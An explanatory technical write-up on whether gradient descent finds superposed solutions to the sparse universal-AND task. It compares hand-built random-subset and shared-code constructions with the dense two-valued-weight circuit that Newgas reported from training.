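# Whether gradient descent finds superposed solutions to sparse Boolean AND tasks

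## The task, and what counts as a superposed solution

A neural network layer performs computation in superposition when it evaluates more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. This can work when several functions share each neuron and only a few of them matter on any given input. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which studies the algorithms that trained networks run, and it would help explain why single neurons in real models often respond to several unrelated things. It is hard to check in a large model because nobody has the list of functions the model is supposed to compute, so researchers train small networks on tasks where they choose the functions. In the most studied of these tasks, the network receives many true/false inputs and must compute the AND of every pair.

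### The network and the task

The input is a list of m values, v₁ to vₘ, each 1 for true or 0 for false. At most s of them are true at once, and s is much smaller than m. The task is to output, for each of the m(m−1)/2 pairs of values, 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) calls this task the universal AND.

The network has one hidden layer of d neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant (its bias) and applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A linear map, the readout, then turns the d neuron values into the outputs:

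y = ReLU(Wv + b)

z = Ry + c

Here W holds the input weights, b the biases, and R and c the readout. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks of this form, by default with m = 100, d = 1,000 and exactly three inputs true. Newgas lists each pair in both orders, so R has ten million weights, compared with a hundred thousand in W. R is deliberately large because it stands in for whatever later layers might use from the hidden layer, and giving it many weights leaves neurons as the only scarce resource.

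The number of neurons matters because they are the only nonlinear part of the network, and AND is not linear. Any linear function f of two inputs, even with a constant added, satisfies f(1,1) + f(0,0) = f(1,0) + f(0,1). For AND, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. The best linear approximation is ½(v₁ + v₂) − ¼, which is off by ¼ in all four cases.

One neuron removes the error entirely:

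ReLU(v₁ + v₂ − 1) = v₁ AND v₂

The sum inside the brackets is −1 when both inputs are false, 0 when one is true and 1 when both are, and the ReLU turns the −1 into 0. The dedicated-neuron solution gives every pair its own neuron like this. It is exact on every input, sparse or not, and needs m(m−1)/2 neurons, which is 4,950 for m = 100 and 499,500 for m = 1,000.

Newgas's default network has about one neuron for every five ANDs, so the ANDs have to share neurons. A neuron that computes ReLU(v₁ + v₂ + v₃ − 1), for example, outputs 1 when exactly two of its three inputs are true, so its value alone cannot distinguish v₁ AND v₂ from v₁ AND v₃. The unwanted contribution from other active inputs is called interference. The usual remedy is to spread each AND over a set of neurons, called its code, and let the readout combine them so that the interference mostly averages out. Hänni and colleagues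 do this by hand, connecting each neuron to a random subset of the inputs.

### From storing features to computing them

The word "superposition" first referred to storage. A layer with d neurons has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but far more nearly perpendicular ones. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that networks exploit this by giving each feature (a property of the input, such as "is written in French") its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Reading one feature then picks up a little of every other active feature, but the total stays small if few are active. In the extreme case, one dimension can hold two features pointing in opposite directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that a readout with a ReLU recovers both features almost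 perfectly when they are rare enough, while every linear readout misses at least half the variance of each.

Storage alone does not produce an AND. If a layer holds v₁ and v₂ in recoverable form, something nonlinear still has to combine them despite the interference. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, point out that the number of neurons needed to store sparse features can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of features. But they prove that an architecture able to compute any chosen list of ANDs, with inputs and outputs both compressed, needs a number of neurons that grows at least roughly as the square root of the list's length.

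### Definitions that disagree

Most authors would accept "more functions than neurons" as a rough description of computation in superposition. They disagree about what else to require, and the disagreement does not follow neatly from which research group they belong to.

The most common test for a superposed solution is whether the model can implement more nonlinear functions than it has nonlinearities when its inputs are sparse. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) and *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) both use this test. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) in effect uses it too, since it describes a network with fewer features than neurons as having no need to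 compute in superposition.

Adler and Shavit are stricter in their earlier paper. They formally require fewer neurons than *inputs*, and they want the inputs, neurons and outputs all to be in superposition. They criticise the first work on the universal AND for giving every input and output a separate coordinate, which they think removes some of the main difficulties. Hänni and colleagues prove one theorem for inputs with separate coordinates and another for inputs that already overlap.

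Newgas distinguishes "computation in superposition", which means computing on inputs that already share dimensions, from "compressed computation", which means computing with too few nonlinear units. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) coined the second term in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* for a network that had to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. Their reason for the new term differed from Newgas's. They suspected that their network's solution depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should, but their experiments were inconclusive.

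These choices decide which trained networks count:

| Trained network | Inputs | Neurons | Functions | More functions than neurons? | Fewer neurons than inputs? | Inputs share dimensions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newgas, default size | 100 | 1,000 | 4,950 ANDs | yes | no | no |
| Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim | 100 | 50 | 100 ReLUs | yes | yes | no |
| Adler and colleagues, worked example | 16 | 16 | 8 ANDs | no | no | no |

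None of the three meets the strictest reading. The network in the last row had two neurons available for every AND, yet training gave the ANDs overlapping codes, and one neuron responds to four of them. This is not superposition by the count, even though neurons are shared, because the network had enough neurons to keep the ANDs separate.

One experiment directly tests how much the requirement on inputs matters in practice. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also trained their network with the 100 inputs embedded as random, nearly perpendicular directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, and training recovered an identical solution. That is encouraging for the simpler setup, but 1,000 dimensions leave plenty of room for 100 directions, so the result is little evidence about inputs that are really crowded.

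From here on, a superposed solution is a network that computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons by sharing neurons between functions, whether or not its inputs overlap. Compressed computation is the case where each input and each output has its own coordinate, as in the first two of the three networks above.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Ball and the Box* that a width far below the number of features is consistent with several mechanisms and does not by itself identify computation in superposition. In their analysis, ANDs are read from a compressed vector, but each AND has its own threshold unit, so the vector's width is limited and the number of neurons is not. Having 100 outputs and 50 neurons also doesn't show that a network computes 100 functions. It may compute 50 of them well and fail on the rest, which is a partial solution. Telling a partial solution from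 a full one requires specifying how much error is allowed for a function to count as computed.

### How much error is allowed

When m = 100 and exactly three inputs are true, three of the 4,950 pairs have both inputs true, 291 have one true, and 4,656 have neither. A network that ignores its inputs and outputs "false" for every pair is therefore right on 4,947 of the 4,950 outputs, or 99.94%.

Accuracy is not the only measure with this problem. The table compares the always-false network with the linear formula ½(vᵢ + vⱼ) − ¼ and a hypothetical network that misses every target by 0.03. For accuracy, an output above ½ counts as "true".

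| Outputs | Accuracy | Mean squared error | Mean squared error, three cases weighted equally | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always false | 99.94% | 0.0006 | 0.33 | 1 |
| ½(vᵢ + vⱼ) − ¼ | 100% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| Off by 0.03 everywhere | 100% | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.03 |

The always-false network has the lowest unweighted mean squared error of the three. It beats even the network that is nearly right about every pair, because that network's 4,950 tiny errors add up to more than three large ones. Minimising this error therefore favours a network that always outputs false. Newgas avoids this by reweighting the loss so that pairs with two, one and no true inputs contribute equally in expectation, which puts the always-false network last, as the fourth column shows.

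The linear formula in the middle row gets perfect accuracy without computing any ANDs in the hidden layer. Each of 100 neurons could pass one input through unchanged, and the readout could apply the formula. If accuracy were the test, this would count as computing 4,950 functions with 100 neurons. But the nonlinearity comes from the cut-off at ½, which is applied separately to each output. An error below ¼ is therefore the minimum requirement for crediting a hidden layer with computing ANDs.

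Hänni and colleagues call a feature weakly represented if there is a direction in the hidden layer along which every true case has a higher value than every false case. The raw inputs already weakly represent every AND, because vᵢ + vⱼ is 2 when the AND is true and at most 1 otherwise. Weak representation is also a poor basis for further computation, because the gap between true and false cases can be arbitrarily small. They show that two weakly represented features can have an AND that no further layer makes even weakly represented. They therefore require one fixed linear readout to be within ε of the correct value for every feature on every allowed input. This is a worst-case standard, and any ε below ½ gives exact answers after rounding.

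Hänni and colleagues bound the worst-case error, a guarantee that trained networks rarely have. Newgas estimates the variance of the error, which reflects its typical size, so comparing the two results requires care.

An average error rate can also hide how errors are distributed across inputs. With 4,950 outputs, an error rate of 0.02% averages about one wrong AND per input, which could mean one error on nearly every input or many errors on a few. In Li and colleagues' model, a layer can have an expected error fraction below 10⁻²¹ and still get at least one output wrong on most inputs. Conversely, in one simulation with an extremely large m, all 4,096 random draws were entirely correct, although the calculated average number of wrong outputs per draw was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. This is possible because the ANDs all read the same stored features, so a very rare bad draw makes an enormous number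 of them wrong at once. It seems reasonable to ask, as Li and colleagues do, that a claim of computation in superposition state which criterion it meets.

The always-false network also scores well when the task covers only some of the pairs. Suppose a network has to compute 50 chosen ANDs out of the 4,950, and exactly two input variables are true each time. On about 99% of inputs, none of the 50 ANDs is true, so the always-false network gets the entire output right. Shi and colleagues raise this point about Adler and Shavit's lower bound, which therefore measures errors only on inputs that make one of the required ANDs true.

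### Existence, training and what was there already

Hänni and colleagues' construction proves that good weights exist for large m and fixed s, but not that training finds them. Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that lower the loss. It doesn't use the construction and may end at different weights. Adler and colleagues studied whether training finds Adler and Shavit's hand-built algorithm, and report that something similar emerges in small networks trained on formulas made of ANDs. Newgas, training on the full set of pairs, found a dense circuit that matches none of the sparse constructions. Training did not produce a dedicated neuron for each pair either, even when the hidden layer was wide enough to have one.

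Decoding v₁ AND v₂ from a trained hidden layer does not by itself show that training put it there. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide hidden layer with random weights already lets a linear readout recover every pairwise AND on sparse inputs. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights formed a similar pattern. In a toy network with a large trained readout, the readout may account for much of a low loss, so the natural control is the same network with its first layer frozen at random values. In a deeper model, as Shi and colleagues stress, a readable AND may also be one that no later layer uses, and only an intervention on the running model can rule that out.

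## Hand-built networks that share neurons among ANDs

Chance does most of the work in the network that Hänni and colleagues build for the universal-AND task. For every neuron and every input they toss a biased coin. With probability p the neuron reads the input with weight 1, and otherwise the weight is 0. Every neuron has a bias of −1, so it computes

ReLU(number of true inputs it reads − 1)

This is 0 if at most one of its inputs is true, 1 if two are and 2 if three are.

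To estimate vᵢ AND vⱼ, the readout averages the activations of all the neurons that take both vᵢ and vⱼ as inputs. These neurons form the pair's code. A neuron with ten inputs belongs to the codes of 45 pairs, so the network needs fewer neurons than it would if each pair had its own.

### A small example

Suppose four neurons each read v₁, v₂ and one other input variable. The table gives the neurons' values on four inputs and, below them, the resulting estimate of v₁ AND v₂.

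| Neuron reads | v₁, v₂ true | v₁, v₅ true | v₁, v₅, v₆ true | v₁, v₂, v₅ true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁, v₂, v₅ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| v₁, v₂, v₆ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| v₁, v₂, v₇ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| v₁, v₂, v₈ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Correct value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When v₁ and v₅ are true, the top neuron outputs 1. This is correct for v₁ AND v₅ but wrong for v₁ AND v₂, which is false. A readout of v₁ AND v₂ that used only this neuron would be wrong, but the other three neurons output 0, so the average is ¼, which rounds to the correct answer of 0.

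If v₆ is also true, a second neuron gives a false alarm, the estimate becomes ½, and rounding no longer works. The construction therefore needs sparse inputs as well as large codes. In the last column, the AND is true and interference makes the estimate too high. The estimate can never be too low in this case, because no neuron outputs a negative number and every neuron in the code outputs at least 1 when both inputs of the pair are true.

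### How averaging and sparsity limit the error

With d neurons, a pair's code has about p²d members, since a neuron reads both inputs with probability p². Any other input reaches a fraction p of that code. If s inputs are true, the average error depends on how many of them belong to the pair:

- With both inputs of the pair true, each of the s − 2 others adds about p to the estimate, so the error is about (s − 2)p.
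- With one true, a neuron in the code needs only one more true input to fire. The error is about (s − 1)p.
- With neither true, a neuron needs two others at once, and the error is only about s²p²/2.

A small p keeps all three errors low, but if p is too small, some pairs will share no neurons and others will share so few that one false alarm ruins the average. Hänni and colleagues choose p = log²m/√d, which gives each code about log⁴m neurons regardless of the layer's width. As the layer gets wider, another true input can activate a smaller fraction of each code.

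With this choice they bound the error by a constant times s²·log²m/√d when one input of the pair is true, and by a constant times s³·log⁴m/d when neither is. For fixed s they combine these into a single bound of order log⁴m/√d. Setting that equal to the permitted error ε gives the width:

d = constant × log⁸m / ε²

This grows more slowly than any power of m, whereas the dedicated-neuron solution needs about m²/2 neurons.

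These bounds hold in the worst case even though the network is random. The probability that a random network fails on any particular input falls faster than any inverse power of m. There are fewer than mˢ inputs with exactly s true variables, so for large m the probability of failing on at least one of them is still tiny. Almost every random network therefore works on all of them.

The same idea works for the AND of every group of n inputs. Hänni and colleagues change the bias to −(n − 1), and they raise p to log²m/d^(1/n) so that every group still has neurons that read all its members.

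### The guarantee at realistic sizes

The theorem holds for "large" m, which is a serious restriction because the width includes a factor of log⁸m. For m = 100, log⁸m is about 202,000 with natural logarithms and 3.8 million with base 2, while using one neuron per pair would take only 4,950 neurons. With a constant of 1 and natural logarithms, log⁸m exceeds the number of pairs until m is a little over 10,000. Setting ε = ¼ multiplies the width by 16 and raises that threshold to about 100,000 inputs. Shi and colleagues make the same point with base-2 logarithms, for which log⁸m is 2.5 × 10¹⁰ at a million inputs.

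Part of this excess comes from the proof. The separate error bounds are smaller than the combined one, and for fixed s they would allow log⁴m in place of log⁸m. The guarantee would still not be useful at m = 100, where log⁴m/ε² is about 7,200 for ε = ¼, even before accounting for s.

The idea can still work at this size, because p need not follow the formula. For Newgas's default network, with m = 100, d = 1,000 and three true inputs, the formula gives p = 0.67. Each neuron then reads two thirds of the inputs, and when one input of a pair is true, the estimate averages about 1.3 instead of 0, which makes it useless. With p = 0.1, each code has about ten neurons, and the typical error is about 0.24 when one input of the pair is true and about 0.06 when neither is.

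Even then, the error in the hardest case is barely lower than that of the linear formula ½(vᵢ + vⱼ) − ¼, which is off by ¼ on every input and uses no nonlinear neurons. So there is little reason to expect training to copy this construction at m = 100. A trained network that used the same 1,000 neurons differently might well have a lower error.

### Two published widths for superposed inputs

Hänni and colleagues also treat inputs that share dimensions instead of each having its own coordinate. Each of the m inputs has its own direction in a space of only d dimensions, and the directions are nearly perpendicular. Their network first estimates every input by measuring the activation vector along that input's direction, then applies the same random subsets as before. The estimation step needs no extra neurons, because both steps are linear and one weight matrix can do both.

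However, the estimates are noisy, and the paper gives two different figures for the width this requires. Its single-layer theorem has d growing as √m/ε², up to logarithmic factors, the figure Shi and colleagues report in their survey. The abstract gives m^(2/3) for the same task.

The paper's only theorem with the exponent ⅔ is about deep networks. Hänni and colleagues alternate AND layers with error-correction layers, which round noisy values back to whole numbers before the noise can build up. An error-correction layer with d neurons can clean up about d^1.5 features, so a circuit that handles m features at each step needs about m^(2/3) neurons per layer. The two figures could therefore apply to different cases, √m to a single layer and m^(2/3) to many layers.

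A rough calculation makes the square root look doubtful even for one layer, at least for random subsets. Measuring an inactive input picks up an error of about 1/√d from each active one. A neuron adds up pm such measurements, and p can't be much smaller than 1/√d or pairs would stop sharing neurons. If the errors have random signs, their sum has a typical size of

√(pm) × 1/√d = √m / d^(3/4)

This stays below 1 only if d is larger than about m^(2/3). At d = √m it would be m^(1/8), which grows with m and eventually overwhelms the signal. The proof sketch for the square-root theorem states that careful tracking of the errors gives √m, but does not include that tracking. For the random-subset construction, m^(2/3) seems the safer figure, although this particular limit does not apply to dense random weights.

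### Giving both inputs of an AND the same code

Random subsets are wasteful if only some of the ANDs matter. Each input connects to pd neurons, but only p²d of them are useful for a given pair. Adler and Shavit avoid this waste by choosing the code before the connections.

Let M be the number of ANDs the network computes. In the simplest case, each input appears in only one AND. For each AND, Adler and Shavit choose a random set of about log M neurons and connect both of its inputs to only those neurons, again with weight 1 and bias −1. Each of these neurons then works like a dedicated neuron for that AND, unless active inputs from another AND that shares the neuron interfere.

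Codes overlap because there are more ANDs than neurons. Suppose the code for v₁ AND v₂ is neurons 1, 2 and 3, and the code for v₃ AND v₄ is neurons 3, 4 and 5. If only v₁ and v₃ are true, neuron 3 receives two true inputs and fires, although neither AND is true. Averaging over each code then gives ⅓ for both ANDs.

Adler and Shavit then remove the error completely. A second set of weights encodes the averages in a new random code, and further ReLUs push small values to 0 and large ones to 1. The outputs are exact and still compressed, so another layer of ANDs can use them without any error carrying over. The averages never appear as neurons, because the averaging and re-encoding combine into one d × d matrix.

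An input that appears in several ANDs feeds the codes of all of them, which works only if the number of ANDs per input is small enough. Suppose each input appears in t ANDs and the layer has about √M · log M neurons. Each input then feeds about t · log M neurons, and two unrelated inputs share about t² · log M/√M of them by accident. When t reaches M^(1/4), this accidental overlap is about log M neurons, the size of a real code, and for larger t it exceeds the intended overlap.

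Adler and Shavit therefore treat inputs that appear in more than M^(1/4) ANDs differently. If both inputs of an AND are this common, each gets its own random code, and the readout uses the neurons where the two codes overlap, as in the random-subset scheme. If only one is common, the rarer input feeds a random part of its partner's code. Inputs in more than √M ANDs also need an extra neuron that detects when two of them are true together and shuts down the part of the network that would otherwise produce many false alarms.

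Every input is common in the universal-AND task. With m = 100, each input appears in 99 ANDs, above the threshold of 4,950^(1/4), or about 8.4. So Adler and Shavit's method reverts to random subsets, with each neuron reading about 12% of the inputs. The theory predicts shared codes for tasks in which each input has few partners, such as the formulas on which Adler and colleagues later trained networks. Not finding shared codes in a network trained on all pairs would therefore not be evidence against the theory.

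### Upper and lower bounds on neurons

The full method needs on the order of √M · log M neurons and a constant number of layers. Adler and Shavit prove this for at most two true inputs at a time. For s true inputs, they run many copies of the problem, grouped in pairs, and assign each input at random to one copy in each pair, so that any two true inputs appear together in some copy without the rest. This multiplies the width by a factor of order s · 2ˢ · log m. The width therefore grows exponentially in s, whereas the separate error bounds for the random-subset construction imply a width growing as s⁴.

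Adler and Shavit derive their lower bound on the number of neurons, d, by counting. Consider a single architecture that must be able to compute the same M ANDs in any order, depending on its weights. There are M! orders, and each needs different weights, so the weights must hold log₂(M!) bits, which is of order M · log M. A network with a fixed number of d × d matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight can hold only a constant times d² bits. So d must be at least of order √(M · log M), which is within a factor of √(log M) of what the construction achieves. Equivalently, d neurons can compute at most on the order of d²/log d features.

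The argument makes no assumption about the activation function or about how the network works inside, and it survives errors on a constant fraction, below one half, of the inputs it counts. It relies heavily on two other assumptions:

- The network must handle any order of outputs. If order does not matter, the count is over sets of pairs instead. The universal AND has only one possible set, namely all of them, so the argument then gives no bound at all.
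- The weight matrices must be d × d. A readout from d neurons to M separate outputs is far larger, and it can store the order by itself.

Storing the order of all pairs of 100 inputs takes about 54,000 bits. Even if each pair is listed only once, a readout from Newgas's 1,000 neurons to the 4,950 outputs has almost five million weights, so it can store the order without more neurons. This is why Hänni and colleagues can go below the square-root bound for inputs with separate coordinates without contradicting it. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that the earlier method beats their bound, which they attribute to the easier setting. Shi and colleagues give what seems the more basic reason, that performing one fixed computation is a different task from being able to perform any computation in a family.

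The lower bound therefore cannot show that a trained universal-AND network has too few neurons. It would matter for a layer inside a larger model, where the next layer is equally narrow and there is no huge readout to compensate.

### What to look for in trained weights

One can check the constructions' predictions against a trained network if each input has its own coordinate. When the inputs are superposed, the decoding step mixes the weights and hides the pattern of zeros and ones.

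Some differences between networks also have no effect on the output. One example is doubling a neuron's input weights and bias while halving its readout weights, so the size of the bias matters only relative to the input weights. Another is reordering the neurons. Training is also unlikely to produce weights of exactly zero and one, so in a realistic match, each neuron's input weights would form two clear groups, one near zero and one at a common positive value.

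Signs and biases are the same in both constructions and in the dedicated-neuron solution, so many large negative input weights, or biases near zero, would count against all three. The columns of the input matrix W are the most useful evidence for telling the two superposed constructions apart. Each column holds the weights from one input to all the neurons. With random subsets, any two columns overlap about as much as chance predicts, whereas with shared codes, the columns of two inputs match much more closely if the network has to compute their AND.

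In the table, M is the number of required ANDs, and t is the number of ANDs each input appears in. The last column describes the shared-code method for t up to M^(1/4).

| Property | Dedicated neurons | Random subsets | Shared codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of input weights that are nonzero | 2/m | p, which is log²m/√d in the proof | about t · log M/d |
| Signs of nonzero input weights | positive, equal within a neuron | positive, equal within a neuron | positive, equal within a neuron |
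| Bias divided by input weight | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Neurons shared by two inputs' columns | exactly one | about p²d, as chance predicts | a whole code if their AND is required, otherwise only accidental overlaps; identical columns for a required pair if t = 1 |
| Readout for one AND | one positive weight | equal positive weights on every neuron that reads both inputs | equal positive weights on the AND's code |

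## The dense circuit learned on all pairwise ANDs

When Newgas trained networks on the universal-AND task, hardly any input weights ended up close to zero, as most would have if training had found anything like the hand-built networks. Every neuron responded to every input, positively to some and negatively to others, and the readout used every neuron for every AND. Newgas described this dense circuit in a March 2025 forum post, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, and again in the paper that July.

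The default network has fewer neurons than ANDs, so gradient descent can find a superposed solution for this task, at least when very few inputs are true.

### How Newgas trained the networks

In the default run, there are only 161,700 ways to choose the three true inputs. Newgas reports training for 6,000 epochs "of 10k batches". Even if this means only 10,000 examples per epoch, training covered each possible input about 370 times. The experiment therefore tests which weights training settles on given plenty of time, not whether the network generalises.

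The loss is a root mean square error with the reweighting described earlier. An error on a pair with both inputs true counts 97 times as much as the same error on a pair with one true input, and 1,552 times as much as on a pair with none. Newgas justifies the reweighting by arguing that a larger network needing many Boolean operations would also have unbalanced training pressure.

Newgas also used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, because real training runs use it. The default width was 1,000 neurons, and other runs used widths from 20 to 10,000.

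### Two weight values per neuron

After long training, each neuron's input weights cluster around two values, a positive one (u) and a negative one (l). A fraction p of the weights are positive. Newgas gives these as representative:

u = 0.1, l = −0.25, p = 0.75

A default neuron with these values would have a positive weight on about 75 inputs and a larger negative weight on the other 25. Only the signs and the ratio matter, and the actual weights are usually about 1/√d in size, or 0.03 at the default width. The value of p is also somewhat uncertain, since Newgas elsewhere describes the balance as roughly even. Newgas found no pattern in which inputs get which value, so the assignment looks random.

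Each neuron's weights also average about zero (0.0125 with the representative values), so an extra true input raises some neurons and lowers others. In the hand-built networks, it can only raise them.

The weights only tend toward two values, and how strongly they do depends on the training data. When Newgas mixed examples with different numbers of true inputs, the weights split less cleanly, perhaps because different values suit different levels of sparsity. Newgas also tried forcing the weights to take two values, with some smoothing so that gradient descent could still adjust them. That network had very few free parameters but converged more slowly than the unconstrained one.

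Newgas scores how close a weight matrix is to having only two values, where 1 is a perfect score. The scale is easy to misread because, by its formula, the lowest possible score is 0.75, and weights spread evenly between the two extremes would score 0.875.

### Four classes of neurons for every pair

For the pair v₁ and v₂, each neuron has either the positive or the negative weight on each, which gives four classes of neurons. The last column is for 1,000 neurons and p = 0.75.

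| Class | Weight on v₁ | Weight on v₂ | Share of neurons | Number of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | u | u | p² | 562 |
| B1 | u | l | p(1 − p) | 188 |
| B2 | l | u | p(1 − p) | 188 |
| C | l | l | (1 − p)² | 62 |

A neuron's class depends on the pair, so a neuron in class A for v₁ and v₂ may be in class C for v₃ and v₄.

To explain how the classes produce an AND, Newgas first ignores all the other inputs and sets the bias to 0.05. A B1 neuron then computes ReLU(0.1v₁ − 0.25v₂ + 0.05), and the other classes follow the same pattern:

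| Inputs v₁ and v₂ | Neither true | Only v₂ true | Only v₁ true | Both true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Class B1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Class B2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Class C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is exactly v₁ AND v₂. Newgas reports that this combination closely matches the readout weights that training found.

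The combination equals (A − B1) − (B2 − C). A and B1 neurons differ only in their weight on v₂, so A − B1 measures what v₂ contributes among neurons with a positive weight on v₁. B2 − C measures this contribution among neurons with a negative weight on v₁. If v₂ is false, both differences are zero. If v₂ is true and v₁ is false, they are equal and cancel. The result is nonzero only when both inputs are true.

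The table describes inputs that never occur in the default run, because three inputs are always true. If one or both of v₁ and v₂ are false, other inputs make up the number. Averaging over the random weights on those other inputs gives a more realistic version:

| Inputs v₁ and v₂ | Neither true | Only v₂ true | Only v₁ true | Both true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other true inputs | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
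| Class A | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Class B1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Class B2 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Class C | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.05 |

The combination still works, and a factor slightly smaller than 4 would bring the last value down to 1. Class A alone would indicate the AND poorly, because its average rises only from 0.20 to 0.26 when the second input of the pair becomes true. The three zeros in the last row follow from the cancellation for any u, l, p and bias, provided the weights on different inputs are independent. In the random-subset construction, by contrast, interference always raises the estimate.

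The remaining error is random scatter around these averages, which shrinks as the number of neurons grows. With the default 1,000 neurons, the example weights give a typical error of about 0.06 when one input of the pair is true and 0.12 when neither is. The random-subset network with the same number of neurons and p = 0.1 had typical errors of 0.24 and 0.06. The dense circuit is therefore much more accurate when one input is true, which is the hard case, but less accurate when neither is.

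The reweighted loss therefore seems important. Pairs with no true inputs are 94% of the outputs, and the dense circuit is noisiest on those pairs. Without the reweighting, its mean squared error would be roughly 20 times that of a network that always outputs false. Training would then strongly favor shrinking the outputs towards zero, and possibly losing the circuit altogether.

The error is also small only in the typical case. With the same example weights, about 3% of the outputs for pairs with no true inputs would be off by more than ¼. The circuit would therefore fail Hänni and colleagues' worst-case standard if the permitted error were ¼, although rounding at ½ would give the right answer almost every time.

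### The readout weights and other Boolean functions

The classes must contribute equally to the estimate but differ greatly in size, so neurons in smaller classes need larger readout weights. If the readout spreads a total weight of 4 or −4 evenly over each class, each neuron gets about 0.007 in class A, −0.021 in B1 or B2, and 0.064 in class C, which is nine times the class A weight. The learned readout also favors class C. When Newgas plots the neurons of a network with d = 2,000 by their weights on two inputs, those in the class C corner have the larger readout weights.

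Other functions of v₁ and v₂ need only a different combination of the same four classes. In the table without interference, exclusive or (XOR, true when exactly one input is true) is

(20/3)B1 + (20/3)B2 − (40/3)C

and v₁ itself is

4A + (8/3)B1 − 4B2 − (8/3)C

Newgas prints the second formula with B1 and B2 exchanged, which gives v₂ instead. This doesn't affect the argument, since the two inputs play the same role. XOR is the harder function to compute, because it puts its largest weight on class C, which has the fewest neurons to average over.

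Similarly, functions of three inputs would need eight classes of neurons. With p = 0.75, the smallest class would have only about 16 of the 1,000 neurons, which fits Newgas's remark that the error grows quickly with the number of inputs.

### Comparison with the hand-built networks

According to Newgas's abstract, the circuit "does not correspond to theoretical constructions". This seems right from a direct comparison of the weights, because the trained network has weights of both signs and almost no zeros.

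However, part of this difference comes from how Newgas generated the data. Since exactly three inputs are true in every example, one can add any number k to all of a neuron's input weights and subtract 3k from its bias without changing its output. Adding 0.25 to the example neuron turns its weights of 0.1 and −0.25 into 0.35 and 0, and its bias from 0.05 into −0.70. After division by 0.35, the neuron computes

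ReLU(number of true inputs it reads − 2)

Apart from scale, this is the same function on every training input. It is also the kind of neuron that Hänni and colleagues use for ANDs of three inputs, except that it depends on about 75 of the 100 inputs.

The negative weights alone are therefore not evidence of a new kind of circuit. Weight decay may explain why training produces them. The version of a neuron whose weights average about zero has nearly the smallest sum of squared weights of all the equivalent versions, and Newgas observed an average near zero. The run with mixed numbers of true inputs is a better test, because the shift changes the output there. Newgas noticed no surprising differences in that run apart from the less tidy weights.

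Several differences remain after the shift. In the table, a neuron "reads" an input if its shifted weight on that input is positive.

| Property | Random subsets | Learned circuit, shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs a neuron reads | log²m/√d, falling with width | about 0.75 |
| Bias divided by input weight | −1 | −2 in the worked example |
| Choice of inputs for each neuron | random | no visible pattern |
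| Neurons used to read one AND | only those that read both inputs | all |
| Sign of the readout weight | positive | positive if the neuron reads both inputs or neither, negative if it reads one |
| Average estimate when the AND is false | above 0 | 0 |

At the default size, the formula for random subsets gives p = 0.67, which happens to be close to the learned value. At d = 10,000 it gives only 0.21, but Newgas reports the same dense design at almost every width. The most important difference is in the readout, where subtracting the neurons that read only one input of the pair makes a network this dense usable.

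Shared codes lead to the same prediction for this task. The dedicated-neuron solution matches the dense circuit worst, because each dedicated neuron has only two inputs.

Weights can form two clusters without the circuit being dense. In the network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained to compute 100 ReLUs, the clusters are at 0.34 and −0.02, and each input has a large weight on only five to seven of the 50 neurons. The number of active inputs varies in their data, so the shift can't be used here, and the lower value really is close to zero. The network looks much more like one in which each input is connected to a random subset of the neurons.

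### The objection that a dense construction already existed

A commenter on the forum post, who had read a draft, pointed out that Hänni and colleagues had already included a dense construction, with weights drawn from a normal distribution. Its readout is very similar to that of Newgas's circuit, though the commenter thought the two worked differently. Hänni and colleagues add the neurons whose weights on the two inputs have the same sign and subtract those whose weights have opposite signs, which gives A + C − B1 − B2. They give every neuron a readout weight of the same size, which suits their construction because a normal distribution centred on zero makes the four classes equally large.

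Newgas replied that the exact distribution of weights probably makes little difference. Two-valued weights have a small advantage because every neuron contributes fully to every AND, whereas weights from a normal distribution are sometimes close to zero. This agrees with the frozen-first-layer control, in which the loss was only a constant factor worse. The paper acknowledges the dense construction in a footnote.

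The objection seems to me largely correct about novelty, if "novel" means a new way to read an AND from a dense layer. Training added a particular choice of weights and a modest improvement in loss.

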